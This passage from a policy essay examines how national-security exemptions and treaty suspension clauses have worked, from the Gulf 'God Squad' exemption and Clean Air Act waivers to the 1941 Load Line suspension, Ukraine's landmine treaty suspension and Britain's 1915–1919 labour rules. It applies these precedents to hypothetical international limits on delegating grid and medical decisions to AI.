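The exemption left some protection in place. The order says that measures already built into the government's drilling programme must continue. The lawyers Noe, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas* that the Marine Mammal Protection Act also still applies, and that no committee can lift it wholesale. But they expect that companies will no longer have to follow the measures that the Endangered Species Act had required to protect the Rice's whale, which lives only in the Gulf. Government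 biologists estimated in 2022 that 51 of these whales remained.

### Was it necessary?

The challengers' best evidence comes from the administration. NRDC cites an Interior Department announcement that offshore oil production reached a record 714 million barrels in 2025, while the Act applied in full and lawsuits were under way. On the day Hegseth signed his finding, he told reporters who asked about energy prices that they "don't need to worry about it". Hours before the committee voted, President Trump told countries short of jet fuel to buy it from the United States because "we have plenty".

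A court had come fairly close to stopping Gulf production, so high output in 2025 does not prove that no court could. In August 2024 a federal court in Maryland struck down the biological opinion on which Gulf drilling relied. The industry warned that a gap before the next opinion could "halt or seriously slow all operations". The judge delayed the ruling's effect, then extended the delay, and the government issued a new opinion one day before the old one lapsed. Hegseth's concern therefore had some basis, but the court's care to avoid a shutdown weakens the case that only a complete exemption could prevent one. A coalition of groups that sued in April similarly argued that there was no evidence of an impending halt, according to *Environmentalists sue to stop sweeping Gulf ESA exemption* (Stevenson, 2026).

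In Bloomberg Law's *Group Asks Court to Reverse ‘God Squad’ Exemption for Gulf Oil* (2026), the Center for Biological Diversity also argues that the reasoning for treating litigation as a security threat "could be applied to any litigation". Any law that people can enforce in court creates some uncertainty for the businesses it covers. If that uncertainty is enough to count as a security threat, a Secretary could justify an exemption from almost any environmental rule on an important industry.

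Opponents also object to the procedure. Harvard EELP's *When National Security Meets Endangered Species* (2026) notes that the committee met without an application, although it ordinarily meets only to consider one. A complaint published by Earthjustice (2026), a group of environmental lawyers, disputes that the committee was "properly constituted or convened". An ordinary application would probably have failed, because the biologists had already identified an alternative to protect the Rice's whale, mainly by reducing the risk of ships hitting it.

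The government replies that section 7(j) applies "notwithstanding any other provision" of the Act, which would include the rules on applications, hearings and alternatives. This is a natural reading, but it lets a Secretary's letter replace weeks of evidence, which Congress may not have intended. The Congressional Research Service considers the text unclear on whether the full process still applies.

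### Which court, if any

The two sides disagree about which court should hear a challenge. In its order, the committee says it acted under section 7(h), the ordinary exemption provision, so only the federal appeals courts for the Gulf region can review its decision. NRDC argues that the committee ignored section 7(h)'s requirements and can't now claim that section's special route to court. It says a district court in Washington can therefore hear the case under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets judges set aside arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. The government's position is awkward because it relies on section 7(h) to choose the court but denies that the section's standards apply. A judge will have to settle where the case belongs before deciding whether national security required the exemption.

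Meanwhile, the exemption has ended older cases. Environmental groups had sued in Maryland over the new biological opinion the day it came out. In June 2026 Judge Deborah Boardman dismissed their case as moot, meaning a ruling could no longer make any practical difference. She gave no written reasons at the time, but the government had argued that the opinion lost its legal force once the exemption removed the requirement behind it. Boardman did not rule on whether the exemption was lawful. A lawyer for the groups said they would keep fighting the exemption in Washington (Farah 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*).

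In a separate case, Louisiana, Chevron and the American Petroleum Institute had challenged the same opinion and won an order for the government to revise it. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Drops Order to Redo Whale Study After 'God Squad' Action* (2026) reported that Judge James Cain withdrew that order in April because of the exemption. The government therefore no longer had to produce a new study of drilling's effects on the whale, although both the oil industry and its opponents had attacked the existing one.

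Opponents had filed five suits against the exemption by mid-April, according to *Another green group steps into 'God Squad' fight* (Stevenson, 2026). Several were still pending in July. In November, *Court kills fourth lawsuit challenging Gulf oil drilling* (WORLD, 2026) reported that another case over drilling in the Gulf had ended, so fewer of the suits may remain.

### The Clean Air Act's two conditions

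Section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act looks much stricter than section 7(j). The President may exempt a plant from limits on hazardous air pollutants only if he determines that "the technology to implement such standard is not available" and that an exemption is in the country's national security interests. Each exemption lasts at most two years, but he can renew it any number of times, for up to two years each time.

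The security condition is looser than the one in section 7(j), because an exemption can serve a security interest without being necessary. The technology condition does more to keep the clause narrow, since an engineer with no security clearance can check whether a factory could buy and install the required equipment.

In March 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up an email address where companies could request exemptions. Within his first six months in office, Trump had issued five proclamations granting exemptions. *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), filed by Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services and nine other groups, counts 170 exempted plants.

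Court records support most of that total. The first proclamation exempted 68 coal-fired power plants, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*. *CleanAIRE N.C. v. Trump* (French and Coombe, 2026) records that another exempted 40 plants that sterilise products with ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. The chemical industry's proclamation lists 52 plants, but the plaintiffs found two apparent duplicates and counted 50. They had no reason to lower the number, so the correction makes their count more credible. These groups come to 158 plants. The remaining twelve include the entire industry that processes taconite, a low-grade iron ore.

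The list is hard to describe as military. The exempted chemical plants belong to an industry whose products mostly become plastics, rubber, paint, adhesives and pesticides. Some of these matter in a war, as soap and cement did in 1915, but the plaintiffs say nobody analysed the plants individually.

The plaintiffs also dispute Trump's claim that the equipment did not yet exist in a commercially viable form. They say many of the exempted plants already used it. Some of the rules the plants were exempted from required no new equipment to reduce pollution, only better practices, such as checking pumps for leaks or measuring the air at the edge of the site. If the plaintiffs are right about the facts, the exemptions were broader than the clause allows, however serious the security concern.

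### Waiting out the rule

A factual test restrains a President only if a court applies it. Twelve environmental groups challenged the coal exemptions in June 2025. That September, Judge Paul Friedman paused the case for six months because the EPA was reconsidering the underlying rule, and repealing it would make the dispute moot. The groups, supported by twelve states, asked him to reconsider, arguing that new exemptions would let the agency "perpetually dodge review". Friedman refused in November.

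In February 2026 the government told Friedman that the EPA had taken final action on its proposal to repeal the rule, and in March the court stayed the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, nobody had won a ruling on whether the exemptions were legal. The stay saved the court's time, and Friedman could reasonably expect the question to become moot. But it also let the government rely on a temporary exemption until the rule was permanently repealed. The two-year limit had little effect here because the agency needed less than two years to change the rule.

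Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services and its allies say that delay was the purpose of the chemical exemptions too. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA delay a rule for only three months while reconsidering it, but an exemption on security grounds gives a company two years.

Four other suits, over exemptions including those for chemical plants and sterilisers, have moved slowly. In March 2026 a judge joined them to settle their shared legal questions, and Friedman took them over in April. The two sides were still filing arguments in late May. As of late October, French and Coombe listed the steriliser case as ongoing, with no relief for the plaintiffs. The exemptions for sterilisers and chemical plants date from July 2025, so more than half of their two years may pass before a court decides whether they were lawful.

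An exemption is also harder to challenge when the President makes the decision. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the President is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a plaintiff can't simply argue that his finding was arbitrary, as NRDC argues about Hegseth's. The plaintiff must show that the President went beyond the power Congress gave him.

### The wind farm rulings

Judges moved much faster when the government invoked national security to stop private projects. On 22 December 2025 the Interior Department suspended construction of five wind farms off the East Coast, citing classified Pentagon reports and the risk that turbines would interfere with radar. Within six weeks federal judges had let work resume on all five.

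Some of the judges asked whether the order fitted the danger, a question they could raise while accepting that turbines can confuse radar. Interference comes mainly from running turbines, yet the government had stopped construction while letting Vineyard Wind, a partly built wind farm, keep producing electricity from its finished turbines. The rulings were preliminary and let work continue while the cases went on, but they show that a judge can test a security claim for consistency without second-guessing the intelligence behind it.

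Courts usually defer more to the armed forces. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted two restrictions on the Navy's use of sonar in training off California, where environmental groups feared it would harm whales, and said that judges should give great deference to officers' professional judgement. That case concerned how sailors learn to find submarines, which admirals understand far better than judges do. Hegseth's finding was partly a prediction about how civil courts would treat oil companies. Judges have less reason to defer to a defence secretary on that, although his view of how much fuel the forces need deserves weight.

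Unlike the wind cases, the Gulf exemption also fell under a clause stating that an exemption "shall" follow from a Secretary's finding. A court that reviewed the Gulf exemption as carefully as the judges reviewed the wind cases might still conclude that Congress had left the judgement to the Secretary.

### Who can sue

The wind developers also had the advantage of being able to show standing, which a plaintiff needs to sue in an American federal court. Standing requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A company with idle ships and crews can prove its losses from its accounts.

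People who object to an exemption often have more trouble establishing standing. NRDC relies on members who use the Gulf, including a scientist who studies its endangered corals and a diver who helps rescue sea turtles. These members will have to connect their own interests to what drilling companies do under the exemption. In August 2026 a judge dismissed a separate challenge to Trump's revival of offshore drilling because the environmental groups lacked standing, at least for now (Farah, 2026, *Trump's offshore drilling revival survives early court challenge*). The company that receives an exemption may know most about whether it needed one, but it has no reason to complain.

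This imbalance would matter for limits on AI delegation. If a security finding released health insurers from the rule that a doctor must make certain decisions, a patient whose treatment was refused by software could point to a concrete injury. It would be much harder to sue over the wider harm that Kulveit and colleagues fear, a gradual loss of human influence over institutions, because everyone would share it and nobody could say exactly when it happened.

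A legislature could adapt the availability test in the Clean Air Act clause and allow an exemption only where no qualified person could make the decision in time. A court could check this condition against staffing records and response times. The doctors whom insurers dismissed might be best placed to challenge an exemption, since they could show that they had lost their jobs and had been available to do the work.

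## Treaties in wartime: suspension clauses and changed circumstances

An exemption that is lawful at home can still breach a treaty. If governments agreed by treaty to keep humans in charge of certain decisions, a minister who exempted insurers or grid companies from a national rule would have to deal with the treaty too. Governments have faced this problem with treaties on working hours, ship safety and landmines. Some treaties let a government suspend them in wartime. Where a treaty had no such clause, governments have argued that circumstances had changed, or they have withdrawn from the treaty.

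### The labour conventions' emergency clause

The International Labour Organisation (ILO) is a body of governments, employers and unions. Its first convention, the *Hours of Work (Industry) Convention, 1919*, limited industrial work to eight hours a day and 48 a week. Article 14 allows a government to suspend it "in the event of war or other emergency endangering the national safety". The *Hours of Work (Commerce and Offices) Convention, 1930* set the same basic limits for shops and offices, and its Article 9 repeats the clause almost word for word.

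The clause does not require the work to serve the war, so a government could use it to lengthen the hours of shop assistants as well as shell makers. It has no necessity test, time limit or review, and a government does not have to tell the ILO about a suspension. The 1919 convention controls ordinary exceptions much more tightly. To allow overtime for a rush of work, a government must consult employers' and workers' organisations, cap the extra hours, require pay of at least time and a quarter, and send the ILO full details.

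Withdrawal was also slower, because a member could not give notice of leaving the 1919 convention until ten years after it first came into force, and then had to wait another year. Until the early 1930s, the text allowed a member to set aside the whole convention only under Article 14.

It is hard to establish how often governments used these clauses, partly because neither clause requires them to give notice. The labour conventions are therefore poor evidence for either side of an argument about AI, since they show neither that a broad emergency clause is harmless nor that governments abuse one.

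### The Load Line Convention in 1941

A load line is a mark on a ship's hull that shows how low the ship may sit in the water. A ship loaded past the line carries more cargo but is less safe in heavy seas.

The First World War delayed international rules on loading ships. Governments had planned to hold a load line conference after the 1913 London conference on safety of life at sea, according to a British diplomatic note published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. The war stopped that plan and kept the safety convention signed in 1914 from taking effect. Governments did not sign a load line treaty until 1930, and it came into force on 1 January 1933, according to the Supreme Court of the Philippines' *International Load Line Convention*.

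On 9 August 1941, four months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt proclaimed that the treaty no longer bound the still-neutral United States "for the duration of the present emergency". *The Attorney General Invokes Rebus Sic Stantibus* (Briggs, 1942), an editorial comment for the American Society of International Law, discusses a request made on 17 July by Harold Ickes, who coordinated the country's petroleum supplies. Since the spring, American tankers had been carrying oil from Caribbean and Gulf ports to ports farther north, where British and other foreign ships collected it for Britain and its empire. Loading the tankers more deeply would let fewer of them move the same amount of oil.

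Briggs found it "far from clear" whether the aim was to relieve a shortage at home or to help Britain. The treaty covered only international voyages, so if the diverted tankers came from the coastal trade, it had never limited their loads. The United States had already relaxed its separate rules for coastal shipping. In October 1941 the government announced that Britain was returning forty tankers to normal American service, but the suspension stayed in force for another four years.

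The American government consulted other countries before suspending the convention. The Office of the Historian's *Suspension of the Load Line Convention for the duration of the emergency* lists a conversation that the Acting Secretary of State recorded on 26 June, three weeks before Ickes's request. The government cabled its ambassador in London on 10 and 21 July, and he replied each time within eight days. It wrote to its ambassador in Cuba on 1 August. By the time of the proclamation, the State Department could announce that eight Latin American parties to the treaty had agreed to the suspension.

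Francis Biddle, the Acting Attorney General, had supplied the legal argument on 28 July. He relied on *rebus sic stantibus*, the doctrine that a treaty stops binding a state once the basic conditions behind it have fundamentally changed. Biddle called this principle "well-established" and said a state harmed by such a change had an "unquestioned right" to suspend the treaty. Roosevelt's proclamation also mentioned that other countries were only partially enforcing the treaty.

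Briggs thought Biddle's opinion was badly argued. Writers on the doctrine of changed circumstances usually treated it as a reason to end a treaty, but Biddle had used it to suspend one. Biddle quoted the lawyer Sir John Fischer Williams but left out his conclusion that a state may not release itself by its own declaration and needs the consent of every interested party or the decision of a tribunal. He also cited an edition of a standard textbook that had not yet appeared, and Briggs found that the previous edition did not support Biddle's argument. "These citations will trap only those who fail to check them," Briggs wrote. The consent of eight countries also did not show that the United States had followed Article 20, the treaty's own procedure, and neither Roosevelt nor Biddle claimed that it had.

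Briggs had the stronger legal argument, but the suspension went ahead. It ended on 1 January 1946, four months after Japan's surrender. In *Revocation Proclamation Suspending International Load Lines Convention*, Truman (1945) said only that the suspension was no longer "necessary or desirable". Because the United States had suspended the treaty rather than withdrawn from it, it could return without negotiating or ratifying anything.

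### Clauses with notice and port inspection

Later ship-safety treaties gave governments an explicit right to suspend the rules, so they no longer needed an argument like Biddle's. The 1948 convention on safety of life at sea, in the text on the New Zealand archive Papers Past, lets any government that considers itself affected by a war, whether fighting or neutral, suspend the safety regulations. The 1966 successor to the 1930 treaty also covers situations other than war. According to the Centre for International Law's *1966 International Convention on Load Lines*, a government may suspend all or part of the treaty in case of "hostilities or other extraordinary circumstances" that affect its vital interests.

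Both treaties have two safeguards that the labour conventions lack. The suspending government must immediately notify an international organisation, which tells the other parties. Those parties also keep the right to inspect the suspending country's ships in their own ports. An overloaded tanker might leave its home port legally and still be detained abroad, so an owner who trades with countries that keep the rule still has a reason to obey it.

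| Treaty | When a party may stop applying it | Notice | Protection for other parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours conventions, 1919 and 1930 | War or another emergency endangering national safety | None required | None in the clause |
| Safety of life at sea, 1948 | A war that the party considers to affect it | Immediate | Inspection in their own ports |
| Load lines, 1966 | Hostilities or other extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests | Immediate | Inspection in their own ports |
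| Landmine ban, 1997 | After withdrawal, but not while the party is at war | Six months | The party stays bound until its war ends |

### The modern test for changed circumstances

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties made Biddle's doctrine much stricter. Under Article 62, a state can rely on a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform their remaining obligations. Robert Kolb, a law professor in Geneva, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that no international tribunal has found such a change since the Convention came into force in 1980.

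The 1941 suspension would probably have failed this test. Although peacetime trade may well have been an essential basis of the load line treaty, the obligation itself had hardly changed, because a tanker could still obey the rule by carrying less oil. Obeying had become harder, but Article 62 does not excuse a state for that reason alone. The United States would also have had to notify the other parties and, unless the case was especially urgent, give them at least three months to object.

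Governments still act on changed circumstances without waiting for a tribunal. According to a United Nations document, the European Community suspended its cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia in November 1991, partly because of the fighting there and its effects on trade. That agreement dealt with economic relations, which war can disrupt directly. The same argument is harder to make about a treaty meant to limit what states do in a war.

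### Ukraine and the landmine ban

Each party to the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel landmines promises "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer the mines. The treaty has no suspension clause. A party may withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over.

Ukraine has been a party to the Ottawa Convention since 2006. Russia never joined, and it has used landmines extensively in Ukraine. On 29 June 2025, Ukraine's president signed a decree on withdrawal. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025) quotes the ministry's complaint that Russia's mass use of mines had created an "asymmetric advantage for the aggressor" and that Ukraine's position restricted its right to self-defence.

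In July parliament chose to suspend the treaty instead of withdrawing, which avoided the rule that delays a withdrawal until the war ends. Babel's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the convention* reports that 299 deputies voted for a suspension lasting until Russia's aggression stops completely. Ukraine's one-sentence notice, printed in the United Nations' *C.N.385.2025.TREATIES-XXVI.5 (Depositary Notification)* (2025), cites the Vienna Convention but no particular article. It dates the suspension from 17 July, four days before the UN passed the notice to the other parties.

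A Ukrainian draft law argued that Ukraine had joined the landmine treaty relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. The invasion, it said, removed an essential basis of Ukraine's consent, which is a condition for invoking changed circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (2025) reject this argument in *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"*. They argue that a country joining a treaty about weapons of war must expect that it might one day be at war, even if it does not expect the particular enemy. They add that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention leaves questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities outside the Convention, so Ukraine cannot rely on Article 62 at all.

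Their reading of Article 73 leaves open what rule applies outside the Vienna Convention. Kolb is more sympathetic to Ukraine on Article 62. He notes that the test is whether the parties actually foresaw the change, not whether they could have, and that Ukraine may have consented on the unspoken condition that it would not face an enemy free to use mines. But he concludes that Ukraine cannot suspend the treaty with immediate effect and remains bound unless the uncertain argument about changed circumstances succeeds. The best reason to agree with him is the treaty's own exit rule, which delays a country's withdrawal until the war it is fighting ends. That delay would have little point if the country could suspend the treaty overnight.

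At least six countries formally objected, including Norway, Switzerland and Colombia, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. At a meeting in December 2025, the parties adopted a report stating that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They called on Ukraine to keep working within the treaty, a mild response that probably reflected sympathy for a country under attack.

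It is unclear how much the suspension changed on the battlefield. In October 2025, the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* noted that there was no information about Ukraine actually using anti-personnel mines. But Ukraine was already investigating reports that its forces had fired them around Izium in 2022. If those reports are right, Ukrainian forces had used the mines three years before the suspension.

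Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland also left the treaty because they feared Russia. None of them was at war, so each could withdraw lawfully on six months' notice. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that the last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026 and that 162 members remain.

Oddly, the rule therefore binds a country under attack but lets neighbours that only fear an attack leave. Kolb worries that states will hesitate to join such treaties if they might face an enemy that is free to use the banned weapon. But most members have stayed, and Global Rift reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines between them. A country that leaves now would have to make or buy new mines, which takes time and is hard to hide.

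According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), new use, production and acquisition of landmines contributed to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the highest total since 2020. The figure is worldwide, so it does not measure the effect of the European withdrawals.

### Treaties that bind in war

The landmine treaty took the words "under any circumstances" from the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1992. Both treaties apply in war as well as peace, but the Chemical Weapons Convention is much easier to leave. A member may withdraw on ninety days' notice, even while it is fighting, if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A treaty's strength therefore depends on its exit clause as well as its wording, because the exit clause determines how long a government that wants to leave remains bound.

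Many treaties do not mention war. In 1817 a British court called treaties "perishable things" whose obligations disappear with the first hostilities. Courts later moved away from that view, and in 2011 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, stated the modern rule in its *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties*. Under Article 3, an armed conflict does not by itself end or suspend a treaty, whether between enemies or between a country at war and a neutral one. The Commission quotes Briggs, who in 1983 called this "established international law" between countries at war with each other.

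This does not mean that every treaty survives. The Commission deliberately avoided a presumption that treaties continue, because it doubted that existing law went so far. Its articles set out an order of steps:

1. If the treaty says what happens in a war, apply that.
2. If it does not, interpret the treaty by the usual rules.
3. If the answer is still unclear, consider its subject, its purpose and the number of parties, along with the scale and length of the war.

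An annex lists kinds of treaties that are likely to continue, including those on human rights, the environment and the conduct of war. It also lists commercial treaties, although the Commission accepts that some may lapse or be suspended.

Under the procedure Caflisch describes in *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*, a state that wants to suspend a treaty because of a war must give notice, and the other parties have a reasonable time to object. If one objects, the disagreement stays open until the parties settle it by diplomatic or legal means. After the war, a party that fought in it can ask for a suspended treaty to resume.

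The articles, which are influential guidance but not a binding treaty, also distinguish the attacker from the attacked. Article 14 lets a state acting in self-defence suspend a treaty to the extent that it is incompatible with that defence. Article 15 bars an aggressor from suspending or leaving a treaty because of the war it started if doing so would benefit the aggressor. But Article 15 applies only once the UN Security Council has identified the aggressor, and any permanent member of the Council can veto that decision.

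### What each design would do to an AI agreement

Suppose an international agreement requires a human to approve any decision to shut down part of an electricity grid or to refuse medical treatment. One country then suffers a wave of cyberattacks and wants AI to make the grid decisions.

Under a clause like the ILO's, the government of a country under attack could suspend the whole agreement that day. Insurers could then also start using software to refuse treatment, although that would not help stop the attacks. The government would not have to tell anyone about the suspension. Other countries might learn of it from rumours, and a rival that suspected a suspension could not easily check. The clause would at least make it easier for cautious governments to join.

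A clause based on the ship-safety treaties would work better. It would require immediate notice and could let a government suspend only the grid rule. Other countries would keep the right to check AI services sold on their territory, as they check ships in their ports. An insurer from the suspending country that did business abroad would still need a doctor's decision for each refusal there. But a human approval that has become a formality is much harder to spot than a ship's load line, which an inspector can see from the quay. Foreign inspectors would have no access to a grid that operates only within the suspending country.

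If the agreement did not mention war, the government would have to argue that circumstances had changed, perhaps by citing the attacks or AI progress since the agreement. Neither is likely to be enough under Article 62, because the grid company could still wait for its operator, just as a tanker in 1941 could still carry less oil. The drafters could weaken the argument further by stating in the preamble that the parties foresee both war and rapid AI progress, because a state cannot rely on a change that the parties foresaw. The result would also depend on the type of treaty, since an agreement that protects patients resembles a human rights treaty and one about trade in AI services looks more like a commercial one.

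A ban written like the landmine treaty would bind the attacked country to the grid rule until its war ended, while its rivals, if at peace, could leave in six months. Governments that expected a war would have a reason to leave early or never join, and they are likely to be the ones with the most advanced military AI.

One country's suspension could also lead others to follow. Under the ILO clause, a rival would need an emergency of its own, but it could claim that an opponent that made decisions faster was a danger to national safety. A third country could then cite both. This would add to the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues expect even in peacetime.

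The pressure to copy a suspension would vary by rule. A country gains no military advantage when a rival keeps doctors in charge of insurance decisions, so it has little reason to copy a suspension of that rule. But a minute saved in defending a grid could matter a good deal. An agreement could therefore put the grid rule in a separate annex, let a country under attack suspend that annex after giving notice, and keep every other party bound by it. This would spare the attacked country Ukraine's position, though its rivals would have to trust that it was under attack.

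## How suspensions ended, and why some emergency measures last

When a government suspends a treaty, the other parties usually have to trust it to return to the treaty. British trade unions had a similar problem in 1915, when the government wanted skilled workers to give up workshop rules that slowed munitions production. The unions feared that employers would never restore the rules, so they asked in return for a promise that the rules would come back.

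### The Treasury Agreement

Most of these rules were customs that unions had won from employers, not laws. Sir Robert Horne, the Minister of Labour, listed them for the Commons in 1919 (Hansard). They covered overtime, night work, the output expected from a machine, and who could do which job. In the same debate, the Labour MP J. R. Clynes said that workers had come to rely on such rules because producing more had often lowered their rates of pay.

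Ministers met union leaders at the Treasury on 17 March 1915 and reached an agreement within three days. The Spectator (1915) summarised its main points. Munitions work would not stop during the war, and disputes would go to arbitration. The unions would relax their rules for the war only, and pay would not suffer when semi-skilled workers or women took over a job. The government would require its contractors to promise in writing that any change of practice was temporary.

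Clynes, who attended as a union delegate, remembered the meeting as patriotic and almost unanimous. But the miners' representatives left on the first day, according to *wartime revolution in trade union conditions*, a history by the TUC, the federation of British unions. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers, whose members' skills mattered most to munitions, signed only after ministers assured it that the changes would apply only to firms doing war work and that those firms' profits would be limited. *The Industrial Peril*, a newspaper report of 25 March, said the government would "use its influence" to restore the old conditions after the war, a much weaker commitment than a legal duty.

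The Munitions of War Act turned the promise into law in July. Fyfe (1917), a Glasgow judge who chaired munitions tribunals, explains in his handbook *Employers and Workmen* that the owner of every controlled establishment automatically became a party to the bargain. Anyone who broke the undertaking, or tried to, faced a fine of up to £50. The Act was to last as long as the Ministry of Munitions, which could continue for up to a year after the war. Fyfe thought the extra year was meant to leave time for restoration.

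The assurance about war work soon protected the engineers less than they might have hoped. An amending Act in January 1916 widened the definition of "munitions work" to cover almost anything suitable for use in war, and officials could add more by order. By 1917 the term included lime, woollen materials, and many gas and tram services. Judges found that it also covered repairs to a colliery's railway wagons. One of them, Mr Justice Atkin, remarked that almost anything "on the earth, in the air, or in the waters" could be used in war. But the promise to restore the rules did not depend on the suspension staying narrow, and it survived.

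Employers also had to keep a record of each departure from custom. When Horne looked through the records in 1919, he found 30,000 to 40,000 cases and did not think the list was complete. Three-quarters of them involved changes such as women working machines previously reserved for men. The records gave the unions evidence of what employers had changed, which nobody would have had if the suspension had been a general understanding.

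### What came back in 1919

Lloyd George, by then Prime Minister, repeated the pledge to unions and employers after the Armistice of November 1918. The two sides negotiated a bill, but the government did not introduce it until shortly before the Whitsun recess of 1919. Clynes complained that the delay had made workers suspicious. An MP asked why Parliament should legislate to bring back customs that had never been law. Horne answered that the government had given its word and had no other way to compel employers to comply.

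The Restoration of Pre-War Practices Act became law on 15 August 1919. Employers had two months to restore pre-war customs and then had to maintain them for a year. The bill set a fine of £25 for each day that an employer failed to do so. A complainant first had to give the employer a week's notice and identify the practice. Factories that had opened during the war had to follow the customs of similar establishments.

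Ministers were ambivalent about the law they were passing. Horne assured MPs that it did not mean going back to customs that held down output, although limits on output were among the customs the unions had given up. Another supporter of the bill, James Seddon, hoped it would soon be "a dead letter" because employers and workers would agree on something better.

Most employers seem to have complied, at least at first. *Law as a Bargaining Weapon* (1989), a history of the Act, cites a count of only 25 complaints in the Clyde valley, a major munitions district. The low number could also mean that workers did not think the law worth using. But the same history quotes the labour historian G. D. H. Cole, who thought union campaigning had persuaded employers to take the "line of least resistance" and let the customs return. The unions were strong in 1919, so employers had good reason to avoid a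 dispute.

The courts were less dependable. A tribunal fined one firm £50 after an appeal judge sent the case back. In another case, a Scottish appeal judge's reading of the Act disappointed the unions, and the Ministry of Labour's most senior official conceded that the decision "certainly is not in harmony with the promises". A firm of Glasgow box makers, accused of keeping women on after the war contrary to custom, won its case in February 1921, when the year of compulsory restoration had already ended.

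Some wartime measures outlasted the suspension they accompanied. The government abolished compulsory arbitration in the war industries, but according to the TUC it left a permanent Industrial Court for disputes that both sides chose to submit. Andrews and Hobbs report that Parliament also protected wartime wage rates, at first for six months, and then extended the protection until it had lasted nearly two years.

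### The women who lost their jobs

Much of the harm from restoration fell on women who had no part in the bargain. Edward Wood, a Conservative MP, told the Commons that 792,000 women were working in July 1918 in trades that the bill affected, and that 450,000 of them were directly replacing men, though he was not certain of the figure. If it was right, the bill threatened the jobs of about 340,000 women who were not directly replacing men.

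Horne replied that the bill barred nobody permanently, since employers had to keep the old customs for only twelve months. Francis Acland, a Liberal, thought a custom would be hard to change once it had Parliament's authority and a year of use. He was particularly worried about new industries, where women had done the work from the start. In July, a speaker warned that extending the bill to new industries would do "a great injustice" to people who had served the country during the war (Hansard, 1919).

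Most of the dismissals came before the Act, so it cannot have caused them. In the first week of March 1919, 494,000 women were drawing the government's unemployment payment, compared with 234,000 men. Munitions orders had stopped, and some wartime agreements already required employers to dismiss women first. Horne said on 14 July that a very large percentage of the women brought in for the war had already left, so he could not estimate how many the bill would affect (Hansard (1919)).

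By November only about 29,000 women were drawing the payment, but many of the others had not found good work. Andrews and Hobbs report that 81 per cent of women's claims failed on appeal, about half of them because the woman had turned down a job that officials considered suitable. Laundries were offering 18 shillings a week, while the payment was 25 shillings, the amount the government thought a single woman needed to live on.

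Not all women were excluded. Women had entered clerical and commercial work without any promise to leave, and Andrews and Hobbs expected them to stay. The engineers' president was willing to let women keep semi-skilled repetition work. In the wool trade, however, employers and unions agreed that women would lose their jobs first if work ran short. As late as April 1920, the Ministry of Labour could not list the trades that excluded women, because the Act applied factory by factory and each custom was a question of fact (Hansard (1920)).

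Restoring a limit on AI delegation could produce a similar conflict. People who had trained to run AI systems during the suspension might lose their jobs when the limit brought back the staff those systems had replaced. These operators would have a reason to oppose restoring the limit, even if the public had been promised it.

### Higgs's ratchet

The British bargain fits poorly with the best-known theory of the lasting effects of emergencies. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that crises were a major cause of the growth of American government in the twentieth century. In his account, government expands suddenly in a war or depression and shrinks afterwards, but not to its earlier size.

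Higgs divides the process into five stages: normal times before the crisis, expansion, a period at the new size, retrenchment, and a new normal. It is a ratchet only if government stays above its old growth trend. If government starts at an index of 100 and grows by 2 per cent a year, it will reach about 122 in ten years without any crisis. If a war pushes it to 180 but it has fallen back to 122 by the end of those ten years, there is no ratchet, even though government is larger than when the war began. If it falls only to 140 and then grows at its old rate, the crisis has left it permanently larger than it would otherwise have been.

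Higgs argues that governments expand their powers in a crisis because the public demands quick action, and because commands hide costs that taxes would reveal. Conscription, for example, lets a government raise an army without paying what volunteers would ask. He argues that some of these powers outlast the crisis because officials and the businesses they serve defend the new programmes, courts have set precedents, and, most important in his view, people have become used to powers that once alarmed them.

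Higgs's historical evidence includes a 1917 wartime law that let President Wilson control gold exports and that President Roosevelt used to close the banks in 1933. The government's wartime support for union organising in 1918 also reappeared in the labour laws of the 1930s. These examples suggest that a power can return long after it seems to have gone, so the state of the law a year after a war may be a poor guide to what the war changed.

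Some of the broader evidence doesn't fit the theory well. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by Econlib (2014), notes that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a relatively mild depression in the 1930s, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Hall and Yonk (2025), in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, defend Higgs by noting that his framework allows for other causes of growth. That makes the theory more plausible but also harder to disprove. Although the federal government fights the wars, their figures show that state and local employment has grown much faster than federal employment since the 1950s.

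In *War and the growth of government*, O'Reilly and Powell (2015) studied wars around the world between 1965 and 2010. They found that war permanently expanded the scope of regulation but had no systematic effect on the size of government. This supports Higgs on his main concern, how much of economic life a government controls.

### Does a ratchet apply to relaxed rules?

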